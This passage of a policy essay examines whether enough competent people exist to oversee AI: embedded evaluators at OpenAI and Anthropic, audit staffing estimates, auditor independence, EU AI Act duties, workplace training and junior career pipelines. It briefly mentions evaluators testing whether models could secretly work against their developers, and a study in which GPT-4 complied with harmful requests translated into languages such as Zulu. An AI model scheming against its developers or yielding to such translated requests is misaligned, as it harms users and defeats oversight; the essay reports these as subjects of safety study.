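OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on 16 November. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run, and Goodfire will study what happens inside the models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge, because the engagements are brief, the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

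The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September could add to the demand. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that it encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". But a company could probably do this with the evaluators it has already invited in.

### A rough estimate of the staff required

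The table estimates how many full-time specialists all this would take in a year. The modest version assumes six developers. It bases the size of the embedded evaluator teams on METR's team at Anthropic, and the size and length of the audits on Apollo's engagement. The thorough version assumes ten developers and larger teams. The other inputs are guesses, which readers can replace with their own.

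| Work | Modest version | Staff | Thorough version | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | 6 people per developer, all year | 36 | 20 people per developer, all year | 200 |
| Annual audits | 6 people for 4 months per developer | 12 | 12 people for 6 months per developer | 60 |
| Tests before release | 4 releases per developer, each taking 4 people 1 month | 8 | 6 releases per developer, each taking 6 people 2 months | 60 |
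| Incident investigations | 4 in total, each taking 6 people 3 months | 6 | 12 in total, each taking 10 people 4 months | 40 |
| Total | | 62 | | 360 |

These totals leave out managers, support staff and everyone who works for a public body. The modest version would need less than twice METR's staff, or about a tenth of the 600 technical researchers in the 2025 count. The thorough version would need 60% of those researchers. If the field keeps doubling every three years, it will have about 1,200 technical researchers in 2028, and the modest version would need about 5% of them and the thorough version about 30%.

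A few dozen researchers changing jobs could staff a modest level of oversight. Thorough oversight would pull many people away from research on making models safer, and that loss might outweigh the benefit.

It would be hard to reduce the number of specialists needed by sharing them between companies. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that AI developers and evaluators have discussed barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, to protect trade secrets. At Anthropic, even METR researchers who collaborate with the company on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. These rules are understandable, but they mean that a specialist who learns something important at one company may not be able to use it at the next.

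Six people per developer may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier AI company. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but Krell replies that banks get whole teams of examiners, who draw on decades of established practice. Krell sells security services, so he has some interest in larger audits, but the Hugging Face investigation supports him. That one incident produced far more material than three people could read, and an embedded team has to follow a whole company.

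### People, money or access?

Barnes, who runs METR, says its problem is finding talent, not money. METR has been struggling to hire enough researchers while advertising salaries of up to $503,000, according to Business Standard, citing a Business Insider interview. METR's finances support her claim. It raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, enough to pay all 35 employees $450,000 a year for four and a half years.

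Yet METR doesn't seem short of good applicants. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says strong interest from candidates helped it hire excellent researchers, including some from top doctoral programmes. The two accounts are consistent if METR can find promising researchers but not enough people to lead them. The advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, which appears to be METR's, asks for a manager who can judge work on many different problems and catch things going wrong early. Few people can have much experience of that in such a young field, and a research fellowship is unlikely to provide it.

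Other evaluators may be in a different position. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem was, "as always", money, because nobody has settled who pays evaluators or how they can stay in business. METR is unusually well known, and the ModelTalk episode refers to its "monopoly on trust". A new group with equally capable staff might struggle to attract donors or get an invitation from a developer. Public bodies also have trouble competing on pay, since METR's top salary is far above the ordinary US federal pay scale.

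More people and money would also achieve little without access. The Hugging Face investigators got a reasonably complete set of transcripts only after OpenAI had invited them back twice, and extra analysts couldn't have made up for the missing transcripts. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in October, says outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access when he left, despite Altman's pledge. He and a colleague believe OpenAI fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on handling sensitive information.

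Access is probably the tightest limit for now, at least on the modest version of the work. Developers can grant it quickly if they choose to, but learning to lead an investigation takes years. If developers grant more access and the Illinois audits begin on schedule, the shortage of experienced leaders should matter much more by 2028.

### Can auditors from the industry be independent?

Much of the relevant expertise comes from the companies that need auditing, and the people who design, carry out and undergo the audits form a small, connected group. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before founding METR. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, now runs AVERI, an institute that develops standards for AI audits and supported the Illinois bill. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues,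 2026), AVERI's main proposal, lists METR's president, Chris Painter, as a contributor.

People who have trained frontier models are useful overseers because they know which records should exist and which explanations sound wrong. Having worked for a developer doesn't make someone loyal to it. Barnes, for example, told TIME that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees. But a former employee may own shares in the company, have close friends there or hope to return. Outsiders can face a similar conflict of interest if their next job is most likely to be with a developer.

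Dependence on developers' goodwill may be a bigger problem than past employment. METR takes no money from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. Even so, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their wish not to discourage developers from inviting in outsiders affected judgement calls in drafting and editing their report, though they stand by its conclusions. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. A commenter on the version posted online as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for these terms and wanted access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which has legal powers to investigate plane crashes without an airline's invitation.

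Commercial ties create a more familiar conflict. Anthropic pays for the work of Accenture's Faculty, and the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter reported by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture has far more staff than METR, so a strict rule against such ties would exclude one of the few firms able to supply large teams quickly.

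The terms of publication vary as well. Anthropic can't veto what the METR team embedded there publishes. It can only remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR may say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators new to the company while they build a working relationship. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

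Developers would have less influence if they couldn't choose their own auditors. Anthropic has proposed rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The Illinois law lets developers hire their own auditors but requires screening for conflicts of interest.

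Regulators could also restrict where auditors come from, but each restriction shrinks an already small pool. A two-year ban on auditing a former employer would have a fairly small effect, because a former OpenAI engineer could still audit Google. A ban on anyone who had ever worked for a frontier developer would exclude both Barnes and Brundage.

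## Will ordinary workplaces and poorer countries have competent overseers?

Most organisations that use AI could name someone to oversee it, but far fewer have trained that person to do it. In a 2024 survey of European workers, only about 15% had taken any training in AI tools in the previous year. Since then, EU lawmakers have postponed the duty to appoint competent overseers and weakened the duty to teach other staff about AI. Poorer countries probably have a worse shortage, though there is much less evidence about them.

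### Who must appoint an overseer, and from when

Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to appoint competent, trained and authorised overseers. The Act's definition of deployers, quoted by the German engineering association VDE, includes public authorities as well as companies, and Article 26 has no exemption for small organisations. A three-person recruitment agency that uses AI to rank job applicants therefore has the same duty as a large bank to appoint a competent overseer.

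The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act, postponed the duty. The new date depends on why a system counts as high-risk:

- 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, for systems that the Act lists by their use, such as assessing benefit claims, creditworthiness or job applicants;
- 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027, for systems that count as high-risk because of EU product-safety law, which includes many medical devices.

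Lawmakers attributed the delay to late technical standards and to national authorities that governments had not yet set up. They didn't mention a shortage of competent overseers, but the delay gives deployers an extra 12 or 16 months to find and train some.

Many deployers will have longer than that. If a system was on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. This exemption also covers new units of the same model, so a private clinic could buy an unchanged scanner program in 2031 and still have no duty under the Act to appoint a competent overseer for it. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. AI products change often, so many will lose the exemption, but suppliers and their customers will have a reason to describe each update as minor.

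Factories get a different exemption. The amendments moved machinery into a group of products that mostly follow their own safety laws, and Article 26 doesn't apply to that group. By August 2028, the Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery rules that reflect the Act's design requirements, including the one on human oversight. A manufacturer will therefore have to build an AI-controlled press so that somebody can oversee it, but the AI Act won't require the factory to employ anyone who knows how to do so, though other workplace-safety rules might.

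### What remains of the AI literacy duty

The Act also has a duty on AI literacy, meaning the knowledge and skills people need to make informed decisions about AI. The duty covers every provider and deployer, including those whose systems aren't high-risk. From February 2025 they had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. Since 27 July 2026 they have only had to take measures to support its development, and the new text adds that they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy" in any individual.

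The change matters because the literacy duty covers work that Article 26 does not. The payment company probably has no high-risk duties for its coding agent, but it has a literacy duty towards the developer who runs the agent. Under the new wording, the company could probably comply by offering an online course, even if the developer learned nothing from it.

Lawmakers relaxed the rule for everyone, arguing that a strict duty didn't suit every kind of organisation and particularly burdened smaller ones. That is a fair point about a bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements, but lawmakers could have relaxed the rule for low-stakes uses alone.

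The weaker duty might also affect high-risk systems. VDE's overview of deployers' duties uses the literacy article to interpret the "necessary competence" of an overseer. Article 26 itself doesn't link the two, so a court could expect more. But if deployers adopt VDE's reading, they will judge their overseers by an article that no longer requires any particular level of knowledge.

The Commission's guidance could settle this. The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Article 26, with particular attention to small firms and local public authorities, and to publish practical examples of how to support AI literacy. Employers will have something to train people towards if the guidelines describe what a competent overseer can do, but will just keep records if the guidelines only list the documents required.

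### How prepared are workplaces?

In the 2024 survey by Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, 28% of employees used AI at work (Cedefop, 2024). Hippe (2025) reports that 15% had taken part in training on AI tools or systems in the past year. If both figures describe the same group, nearly half of the AI users had no recent AI training, even assuming that every trained worker was a user.

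Many workers didn't expect this to improve. In *AI and the EU skilling challenge*, Pouliakas and Becuwe report that 44% thought their employer was unlikely to provide training to deal with AI. The training gap was wider for women, older workers and those with low or medium skills, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. Some of these people will have to question an AI system's decisions in their jobs, for example in call centres or care homes.

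It is less clear how many people need training. Pouliakas and Becuwe put the share of workers who will need new knowledge and skills because of AI at 61%, while Hippe puts the share who need them at 42%. The two figures may come from different questions. Both rely on workers to judge their own needs, and workers who don't know how an AI system fails may not realise they have anything to learn.

The survey is also too old to show the effect of the literacy duty, which began about nine months after the interviews ended. Poland Insight's *Employers push harder on AI use but only 43% provide advanced tools* reports that 39% of employees in another survey had received AI training at work, mostly in optional courses. That survey's sample and questions may differ from Cedefop's, so the gap between 15% and 39% is weak evidence of progress. In both surveys, "training" could mean an hour on writing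 prompts, so neither figure shows how many people have learned to find an AI system's mistakes.

General knowledge of AI doesn't fill the gap. In a British survey of 1,189 adults in early 2024, Wickett-Whyte and colleagues found that 97% had heard of AI but only 17% could explain in detail what it was. Overseers don't need to be able to explain neural networks in detail, but a caseworker who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers in a database will probably look for the wrong kinds of error.

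The number of workplaces that need overseers is growing quickly. The share of EU businesses with at least ten employees that use AI rose by nearly half in one year, from 13.5% in 2024 to about 20% in 2025, according to Eurostat figures cited in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). If the number of workers using AI grew at the same rate, employers would have had to increase the number of trained workers by nearly half to keep the trained share constant.

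A shortage of skills keeps some firms from adopting AI. Among companies that considered AI and decided against it, 70.3% cited a lack of relevant skills, compared with 53.6% for legal uncertainty and 38.4% for cost, according to Eurostat figures reported by AI World. Euronews (2026) also identifies a lack of technical expertise as the most significant obstacle for medium and large companies. This is slightly reassuring, since the firms that did adopt AI may be better prepared than average.

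However, employees can start using a chatbot without waiting for their employer to adopt one. Wickett-Whyte and colleagues warn that organisations with no plans to use AI therefore still need rules against misuse. Such a firm may have AI output in its contracts and customer letters but nobody appointed to check it. Eurostat's figures cover businesses, so they don't show how ready a benefits office is.

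### Are employers hiring people for oversight?

In 2022 employers rarely mentioned responsible AI when advertising for AI workers. OECD's *The human behind the machine* (2023) examined online vacancies in 14 countries for people who develop, adapt or maintain AI systems, and counted those that mentioned phrases such as "AI ethics", "responsible AI" or "trustworthy AI". These made up 0.5% of AI vacancies in the United States, 0.4% in Britain and Germany, and 0.3% in Spain. Only 0.84% of all American vacancies asked for AI skills, so about four in every 100,000 asked for AI skills and also mentioned responsible AI.

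The share had been growing fast, from 0.1% in the United States in 2019, but another fivefold increase by 2025 would have brought it to only 2.5% of AI vacancies.

The search terms understate demand for people who oversee AI at work. A hospital advertising for a clinical safety officer, or a bank seeking someone to validate its credit models, might never use the word "ethics". The OECD's sample would not include an advertisement for a caseworker, even if half the job were reviewing an AI system's recommendations. The OECD's figures are better evidence about demand for specialists in responsible AI than about demand for workplace overseers.

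Comparable figures for later years are hard to find. Wickett-Whyte and colleagues analysed British vacancy data that end in 2023 and don't separate people who build AI from people who test it. A more useful measure would be the share of advertisements for ordinary jobs, such as nursing, lending and benefits work, that include tasks like reviewing or overriding automated decisions. If that share doesn't rise before December 2027, employers are probably planning to give oversight to the staff they already have.

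### A hospital and a benefits office

The same legal duty can differ in practice between workplaces, as two examples show. The first is the hospital whose software checks brain scans for bleeding. The second is a public office where an AI system flags applications for sickness benefit as possibly fraudulent and a case handler then decides. Draft guidelines from the European Commission class this kind of fraud detection as high-risk because a flag can delay or stop a payment even though a person makes the final decision. The law doesn't specify job titles or hours, so the staffing below is only a plausible arrangement.

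| | Hospital | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer | A radiologist for each scan, a clinical safety officer for the software as a whole | The case handler who receives the flag |
| Existing training | Years of reading scans without AI | Benefit rules and interviewing, perhaps little statistics |
| Time | Part of reading the scan | An extra investigation for each flag |
| Authority | Can overrule the software in the final report | Can clear a claim, but probably can't suspend the system |
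| Duty starts | August 2028 if medical-device law makes the software high-risk | December 2027, or August 2030 for an unchanged existing system |

The evidence the radiologist needs to check the software's answer is on the screen, which makes the job easier in one important respect than the case handler's. A case handler usually can't tell from an application whether it is fraudulent, and may have to request payslips, telephone an employer or interview the claimant.

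This takes a lot of time, because most flags may be wrong even if the system is fairly accurate. Suppose 200 of 10,000 applications are fraudulent, and the system flags 90% of the fraudulent ones and 5% of the honest ones. It will flag 180 fraudulent applications and 490 honest ones, so 73% of its flags will be false. At two hours each, investigating all 670 would take one person about 36 working weeks. If the office allows 15 minutes for each flag, the work will take less than five weeks, but the case handler will mostly have to trust the system.

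The case handler also needs to know that most flags are false, which they can't learn from any single file. Somebody in the office has to track how investigations end and tell the case handlers. A hospital has a safety officer to watch for such patterns. A benefits office that names only its case handlers as overseers will have nobody in that role.

The two overseers also learn about their mistakes differently. If the radiologist wrongly dismisses a bleed, the patient's condition will often reveal it. If the case handler wrongly confirms a fraud flag, the claimant may appeal, but may also give up, in which case the office will record a successful detection. If the case handler clears a claim that turns out to be fraudulent, the file will show who cleared it. So agreeing with the system is safer for the case handler, and a training course would not change that.

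Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a tool that summarises medical reports for a case handler is exempt from the high-risk category, partly because the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. But once the tool is exempt, Article 26 doesn't oblige the office to check that the case handler has the competence and time to do this. Case handlers with forty files a day may well read only the summary, and if it leaves out a relapse, a sick person could lose their benefit. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* describes the guidelines as a draft open to consultation, so the Commission could still close this gap.

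Under the same draft, a system that only prioritises patients in an emergency department is high-risk because of its use, so the December 2027 deadline applies to it. A hospital might therefore need a competent overseer for that system eight months before it needs one for its brain-scan system. Training both overseers at once would be simpler.

### Small firms and large ones

Large firms use AI much more than small ones. In 2024, 41% of large EU businesses used it, compared with 21% of medium-sized ones and 11% of small ones, according to Eurostat figures in Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026* (2026). So nearly nine in ten small firms had no AI of their own to oversee. Use across all EU businesses grew by nearly half in 2025, so that share has probably fallen, and most large firms may well use AI by now.

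A lack of skills seems to be about equally common as an obstacle to adopting AI in small, medium-sized and large firms. Among businesses that had considered AI but not adopted it, 70.9% of small firms, 69.2% of medium-sized firms and 65.1% of large firms cited it. AI World concludes that the shortage isn't specific to small companies, but these figures leave out firms that never considered AI, which might include many small firms with no technical staff.

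Oversight is also likely to take up a larger share of staff time at a small firm, whatever skills the firm has. Somebody has to learn how the system fails, set up tests and read the logs, and that work doesn't shrink in proportion to the workforce. If it takes half of one person's time, that is 0.05% of staff time at a company with 1,000 employees and 5% at a company with ten. A very small firm may also have nobody to check the system except the person who uses it.

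Small firms can therefore easily end up with an overseer in name only. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an opinion piece for privacy professionals, complains that teams asked for proof of human oversight point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. The piece doesn't measure how common this is, but it would be unsurprising when there is no agreed standard for meeting the duty.

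Sharing overseers would help with part of the work. A trade association could employ one person to test a recruitment tool that 200 agencies use, and tell all of them which groups of applicants the tool ranks unfairly. The supplier could do the same, though it has less reason to look hard for faults. Neither could decide whether to overrule the tool about a particular applicant, so each agency would still need someone able to do that.

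### Countries that import their AI systems

Skills vary even among rich countries. In the OECD's data, the share of vacancies requiring AI skills in 2022 was six times as high in the United States as in Belgium. In Cyprus, 9.27% of businesses used AI in 2025, less than half the EU average. Nearly all the evidence so far comes from rich countries. The 14 countries in the OECD's data are all rich, and the Cedefop and Eurostat surveys cover only the EU.

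A country that buys its AI systems abroad may benefit from other countries' laws. If a manufacturer adds a stop control and clear warnings to a medical device for the EU market, a clinic in Malawi that buys the same device will probably get them too. But EU law won't require the clinic to appoint someone who understands the warnings, and the clinic may have nobody qualified for the role.

Testing done in rich countries can also miss the failures that matter elsewhere. Google researchers led by Emma Beede studied an AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease at 11 clinics in Thailand. The system rejected about a fifth of the nurses' photographs as too poor to assess, partly because the clinics couldn't darken their examination rooms enough. The nurses were best placed to notice this, and they didn't need to know much about machine learning to do so. This suggests that useful local oversight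 is possible without local AI experts, if somebody collects the nurses' complaints and the supplier has to act on them.

Testing a system in only one language can also miss faults. In 2023, researchers at Brown University found that GPT-4 refused almost all of a set of harmful requests in English, but complied with many of them when they were translated into languages such as Zulu. Newer models may well do better, but a health ministry still can't assume that a chatbot tested in English will give safe advice in its country's languages.

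Finding out takes less work than one might expect. Suppose a ministry wants to show that a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice less than 1% of the time in each of five languages. As with the payment agent's code changes, that takes about 300 faultless answers in each language. If a clinician needs five minutes to judge an answer, the 1,500 answers would take 125 hours, or about three working weeks. The clinicians must speak the languages fluently, and somebody has to choose realistic questions. The ministry would also have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model. But countries that share a language could share the results, so Kenya and Tanzania wouldn't both need to run the Swahili test.

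Reviewing every output would be much harder to staff. A country with very few radiologists can't have one confirm each AI reading, so it must often choose between an AI system with little oversight and no reading at all. The system could easily be the better option if it has passed a good local test. The country's few experts would then do more good by testing systems before the government buys them and auditing a sample of readings afterwards than by supervising the software in one hospital.

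But a test before purchase won't reveal a fault that appears later. Someone has to be able to switch the system off, and clinics need another way to treat patients while it is off. A clinic that has come to depend on the software may not have one.

### Do training programmes work?

Governments have responded mainly with strategies, frameworks and courses. Bardak reports that several countries have added AI skills to their national AI strategies, and that workers can choose between employer-led courses, bootcamps and partnerships between universities and industry. But Bardak warns that there may not be enough training to meet demand, especially for general AI literacy, and that workers need guidance specific to their occupation, which a national course on AI basics can't easily provide. In May 2024, Britain published a competency framework for businesses that sets out the skills needed to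 use AI responsibly.

It is hard to find evidence that any of these programmes makes people better at catching AI errors. Governments can count how many people finish a course, but a caseworker could finish one and still confirm false fraud flags at the same rate.

A fairly small trial would provide better evidence. A benefits agency could randomly choose half of its caseworkers to take a course first, then test everyone on AI recommendations containing planted errors and compare how many each group finds. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 50% to 60% in the share of errors caught, the agency would need about 385 chances to catch an error in each group. With ten planted errors per person, that is around 40 people per group, or somewhat more because some people are consistently better at this than others. The agency would also have to count how often each group rejected correct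 recommendations.

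## Will new workers still learn to judge what AI produces?

New workers who hand their tasks to AI seem to learn less about judging the results. Employers also have fewer young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI than earlier trends would suggest, though economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI. If both patterns last, fewer people will eventually be able to check AI's work, and they may be worse at it. It is too early to observe such a decline, because most people who started work after ChatGPT came out are still juniors.

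### Learning to check by doing

In the payment example, the engineer who asks where the code creates the refund label once spent a weekend recovering double refunds. Engineers like her learn to check refund code by writing it, getting it wrong and clearing up afterwards. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in other professions. Lawyers advise clients only after years of reviewing contracts, and data scientists learn how unreliable data can be by working with a lot of it. Entry-level work therefore also trains people to judge such work later. When an agent writes the refund code, the company still gets the code, but no engineer gains the experience of writing it.

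Gan turns this claim into two equations. In slightly simplified notation, a person's skill at checking changes from one year to the next like this:

sₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ) × sₜ + Φ(λ × eₜ × hₜ)

where:

- s is the person's skill at checking;
- δ is the share of that skill that fades each year;
- e is the share of the job that is execution;
- h is the amount of human work that execution still takes;
- λ is a scaling factor;
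- Φ converts the practice into new skill.

As AI takes over execution, h falls and the person gains less skill each year. The size of the drop depends on the shape of Φ, which Gan does not estimate. If a junior learns far more from the first twenty bugs than from the next two hundred, AI could take over most of the work and the junior would still gain nearly as much skill. If judgement comes only from long exposure to rare failures, a junior who loses half of the practice might gain only about half as much skill.

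The other equation counts senior checkers:

Sₜ₊₁ = (1 − d) × Sₜ + μ × Nₜ₋L

Here S is the number of seniors, d is the share of them who leave each year, N is the number of people entering the profession, L is the number of years it takes to reach senior level, and μ is the share of entrants who become senior.

Suppose a country has 1,000 senior payments engineers, 3.3% of them leave each year, and a new one takes ten years to train. To keep the number steady, 33 juniors have to become seniors every year. In 2026, employers permanently cut junior hiring by 20%. The number of seniors stays the same for ten years, because everyone who becomes senior before 2036 has already started work. After that, only about 26 people a year become seniors, and the total gradually falls towards 800. It reaches 900, half of the eventual decline, around 2057.

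A decline this slow is easy to miss, but it leaves time to change course. In 2041, fifteen years after the cut, the country would still have about 970 senior engineers. If employers went back to normal hiring after five years, the total would never fall much below 970.

Both the decline and any recovery would be faster among specialist overseers. METR has hired researchers in their twenties, so the lag may be five years or less, and people in a young field change jobs often. With a five-year lag and 10% leaving each year, half of the decline would happen within about 12 years of the cut, instead of 31.

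Total checking capacity is the number of seniors multiplied by their average skill, so if both fall by 10%, capacity falls by 19%. Gan points out that fewer entrants would mean fewer seniors under any theory in which juniors become seniors. The prediction that each senior would also be worse at checking is the distinctive one, because it follows only if skill comes from practice.

Testing that prediction will take years. In Gan's scenario, practice starts to fall in 2022, and the number of senior workers would start to fall behind 6, 10 or 15 years later, in about 2028, 2032 or 2037. Any loss in the quality of checking would show up later still. Gan's employment data end in 2025, so the steady number of senior workers today isn't evidence for or against the theory. The earliest useful evidence may come from comparing professions, since mid-career people should start checking badly soonest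 in the professions that automated entry-level work first.

A shortage could also make itself worse. Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, argues that a smaller pool of experienced people would make each check more expensive, so organisations would check less, even in fields such as medicine where doctors still review AI's output. Cao has no data on the size of the pool. The cost model of Catalini, Hui and Wu implies the same effect, because it assumes that experience lowers the cost of checking.

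### Who pays for the training?

Employers may stop training new workers even if they will need experienced people later. As the economist Gary Becker explained, a firm that teaches general skills can lose the employee to a rival, so it has little reason to pay for the teaching.

In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano describes how firms get round this by having juniors earn money for the firm while they learn. A law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for contract review by a first-year associate. If AI reviews the contracts, that income may disappear, and the firm would have to train the associate at a loss.

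*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models an expert and an apprentice who can neither pay for training up front nor credibly promise to pay later. The apprentice instead does menial work in exchange for training, which gives the expert a reason to stretch the training out. AI makes the apprentice's labour less valuable by doing the menial work, but it may also make trained people more productive, which gives experts more reason to take on apprentices. Rayo told Kellogg Insight (2026) that the outcome depends on which effect prevails.

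AI's effect on training depends on the ratio between the value of what a trained graduate produces with AI and the value of what AI produces alone. If the ratio is above e, about 2.72, training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. Suppose AI alone does work worth $40 an hour and a graduate with AI does work worth $120. The ratio is 3, which is above the threshold. If better AI raises the two figures to $60 and $150, the graduate's work is worth more than before, but the ratio falls to 2.5. Below the threshold, training gets shorter because the expert has less knowledge left to sell, and further progress in AI could end it.

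I would not expect a real law firm's threshold to be 2.72, because that number comes from a very simplified model of a career. More generally, making experts more productive isn't enough to protect training. Experts also have to stay well ahead of what AI can do without them.

Ide (2026) examines who teaches junior workers in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*. In his model, people work first as novices and then as experts, and each novice ends up exactly as skilled as the expert they worked for. Novices would accept very low wages to work for the best experts, but wages can't go below zero, and novices can't borrow against the knowledge they would gain because lenders couldn't repossess it.

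Automation means the best experts need fewer novices. The other novices move to less skilled experts, learn less, and later teach less to novices of their own. Suppose the best payments engineer in a city used to take on six juniors and now takes three, while the other three find jobs with a mediocre engineer. All six still have jobs, and output rises at once, but the best engineer's methods spread more slowly. In Ide's model, this can reduce long-run growth even if every novice still gets plenty of practice.

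The result reverses if AI saves the best experts so much supervision time that they take on more novices in total, or if new technology creates tasks that need people. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI looks more like displacement, possibly because the time savings are still small or because an expert can give attention to only a limited number of people.

Afrouzi and colleagues assume that people learn from the tasks they do themselves, at a rate proportional to how many tasks firms leave to them. In their model, managers also use AI to create new tasks, which gives juniors more to learn from. When the potential for learning on the job is high enough, the same technology can lead to either of two outcomes. In one, firms automate little, so juniors learn quickly and become skilled managers, who create more work for the next juniors. In the other, firms automate most entry-level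 work, so few people learn and there are few good managers to create new tasks. Cheaper AI improves the first economy but pushes the second towards a trap in which nobody learns on the job.

Firms' profits are about the same in both patterns, so shareholders would have little reason to object to the bad one. Junior wages are lower in the good pattern, because cheap juniors make automation less attractive, but workers earn enough later to be better off over their lifetimes. A government that judged by starting salaries could therefore prefer the bad pattern. The model doesn't predict which pattern a real economy will end up in.

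*Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) adds a reason why young people themselves might avoid careers that depend on experience. Automating junior tasks moves a career's earnings to later in life, which makes the career less attractive to someone choosing at 20. Fewer people then choose these careers, and if the savings from automation are small, output ends up lower than before.

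These economists disagree about whether anything has gone wrong that a government could fix. Afrouzi and colleagues argue that firms automate too much because no single firm considers the effect on everyone's learning. Ide argues that the problem is that novices can't pay for good mentors. Asriyan and colleagues find that the whole transition is Pareto efficient, meaning that no policy could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. Even if they are right, a programme to preserve junior jobs might still be worthwhile, for example to keep AI systems under competent supervision, but someone would end up worse off.

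### Are employers taking on fewer juniors?

The best-known evidence comes from American payroll records. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% after late 2022 compared with other workers, as Gan reports. The Washington think tank AEI (2025) gave 13%, from an earlier version of the study. In an August 2026 update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, the three economists put the gap at 19%. The change was in the number of jobs, not in pay, and it was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

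That is close to the 20% in the payments example, but the figures measure different things. The 19% is a gap relative to peers, so the number of young people in these jobs may have fallen by less if their peers' employment was growing. It also counts people in work rather than new entrants. And a graduate who would have become a programmer may now be learning to check something else, such as drug charts.

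Company-level data show a similar pattern. Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger used career records of about 65 million American workers to study firms that had advertised for someone to introduce generative AI. Within six quarters of early 2023, junior employment at these firms had fallen by about 9% relative to other firms. The decline came from reduced hiring rather than more dismissals. Senior employment showed no break in its trend.

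Chinese researchers have found signs that it is getting harder for new workers to get started. According to Gan, employers now ask for more education and experience in the occupations most exposed to language models. If every employer does this, new workers will have nowhere to gain that experience. Another study, using data from the same recruitment platform, found that after ChatGPT's release these occupations drew more applications but employers gave fewer positive replies.

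Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler dispute AI's effect on hiring. The occupations most exposed to AI are mostly ones that people can do from home. When they analyzed both factors together, the estimated effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero, while the effect of remote work remained. This is a serious objection to studies that compare occupations. It seems less damaging to Hosseini and Lichtinger's study, which compared firms that were adopting AI with firms that weren't, though early adopters may also have more people working from home.

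Higher interest rates are another possible cause, because many occupations exposed to AI are in industries that depend on borrowing. Adjusting for this made little difference in Gan's comparison of growth in white-collar occupations from 2019 to 2025, but that comparison covered workers of all ages.

If firms hire fewer juniors, there will be fewer seniors to check AI's work in ten years, whether firms cut back because of AI or because supervising juniors over video calls is tiresome. The remedy depends a lot on the cause, though, since restricting AI wouldn't bring back jobs that remote work had removed.

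Gan found no effect on young people. He compared workers aged 22 to 30 with those aged 35 to 64, using about 185,000 yearly observations from a US household survey between 2019 and 2025. After 2022, young people's chances of being employed did not worsen more in occupations that involve a lot of execution, or in those where AI could do more of the work. The test could have detected a drop of about 0.8 percentage points in a group where 97.6% had jobs.

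However, the survey test leaves out the people who matter most here. It covers only people who are working or looking for work, and it assigns unemployed people to their last occupation. A graduate who applied to be a programmer but took a job in a shop isn't counted among the programmers, and one who went back to university isn't counted at all. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that firms had slowed their hiring, which this test can't detect, so the two results are compatible.

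Ide worries about who teaches new workers, which job counts also wouldn't show. He cites anecdotal reports that some graduates are going to smaller, mid-tier firms that used to struggle to attract them. Those graduates would count as successful hires in all of these datasets.

It seems likely that fewer young people are starting in the occupations most exposed to AI than would have otherwise, but it is quite uncertain how much of this AI has caused. It is also unclear whether the drop will last. The equation for the number of seniors gives an alarmingly low figure only if entry stays low for a decade or more.

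### Do people learn less when AI does the work?

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with an experiment on programmers. According to DevClass (2026), Anthropic's fellowship programme supported the work partly out of concern that people with weaker skills would find it harder to supervise capable AI.

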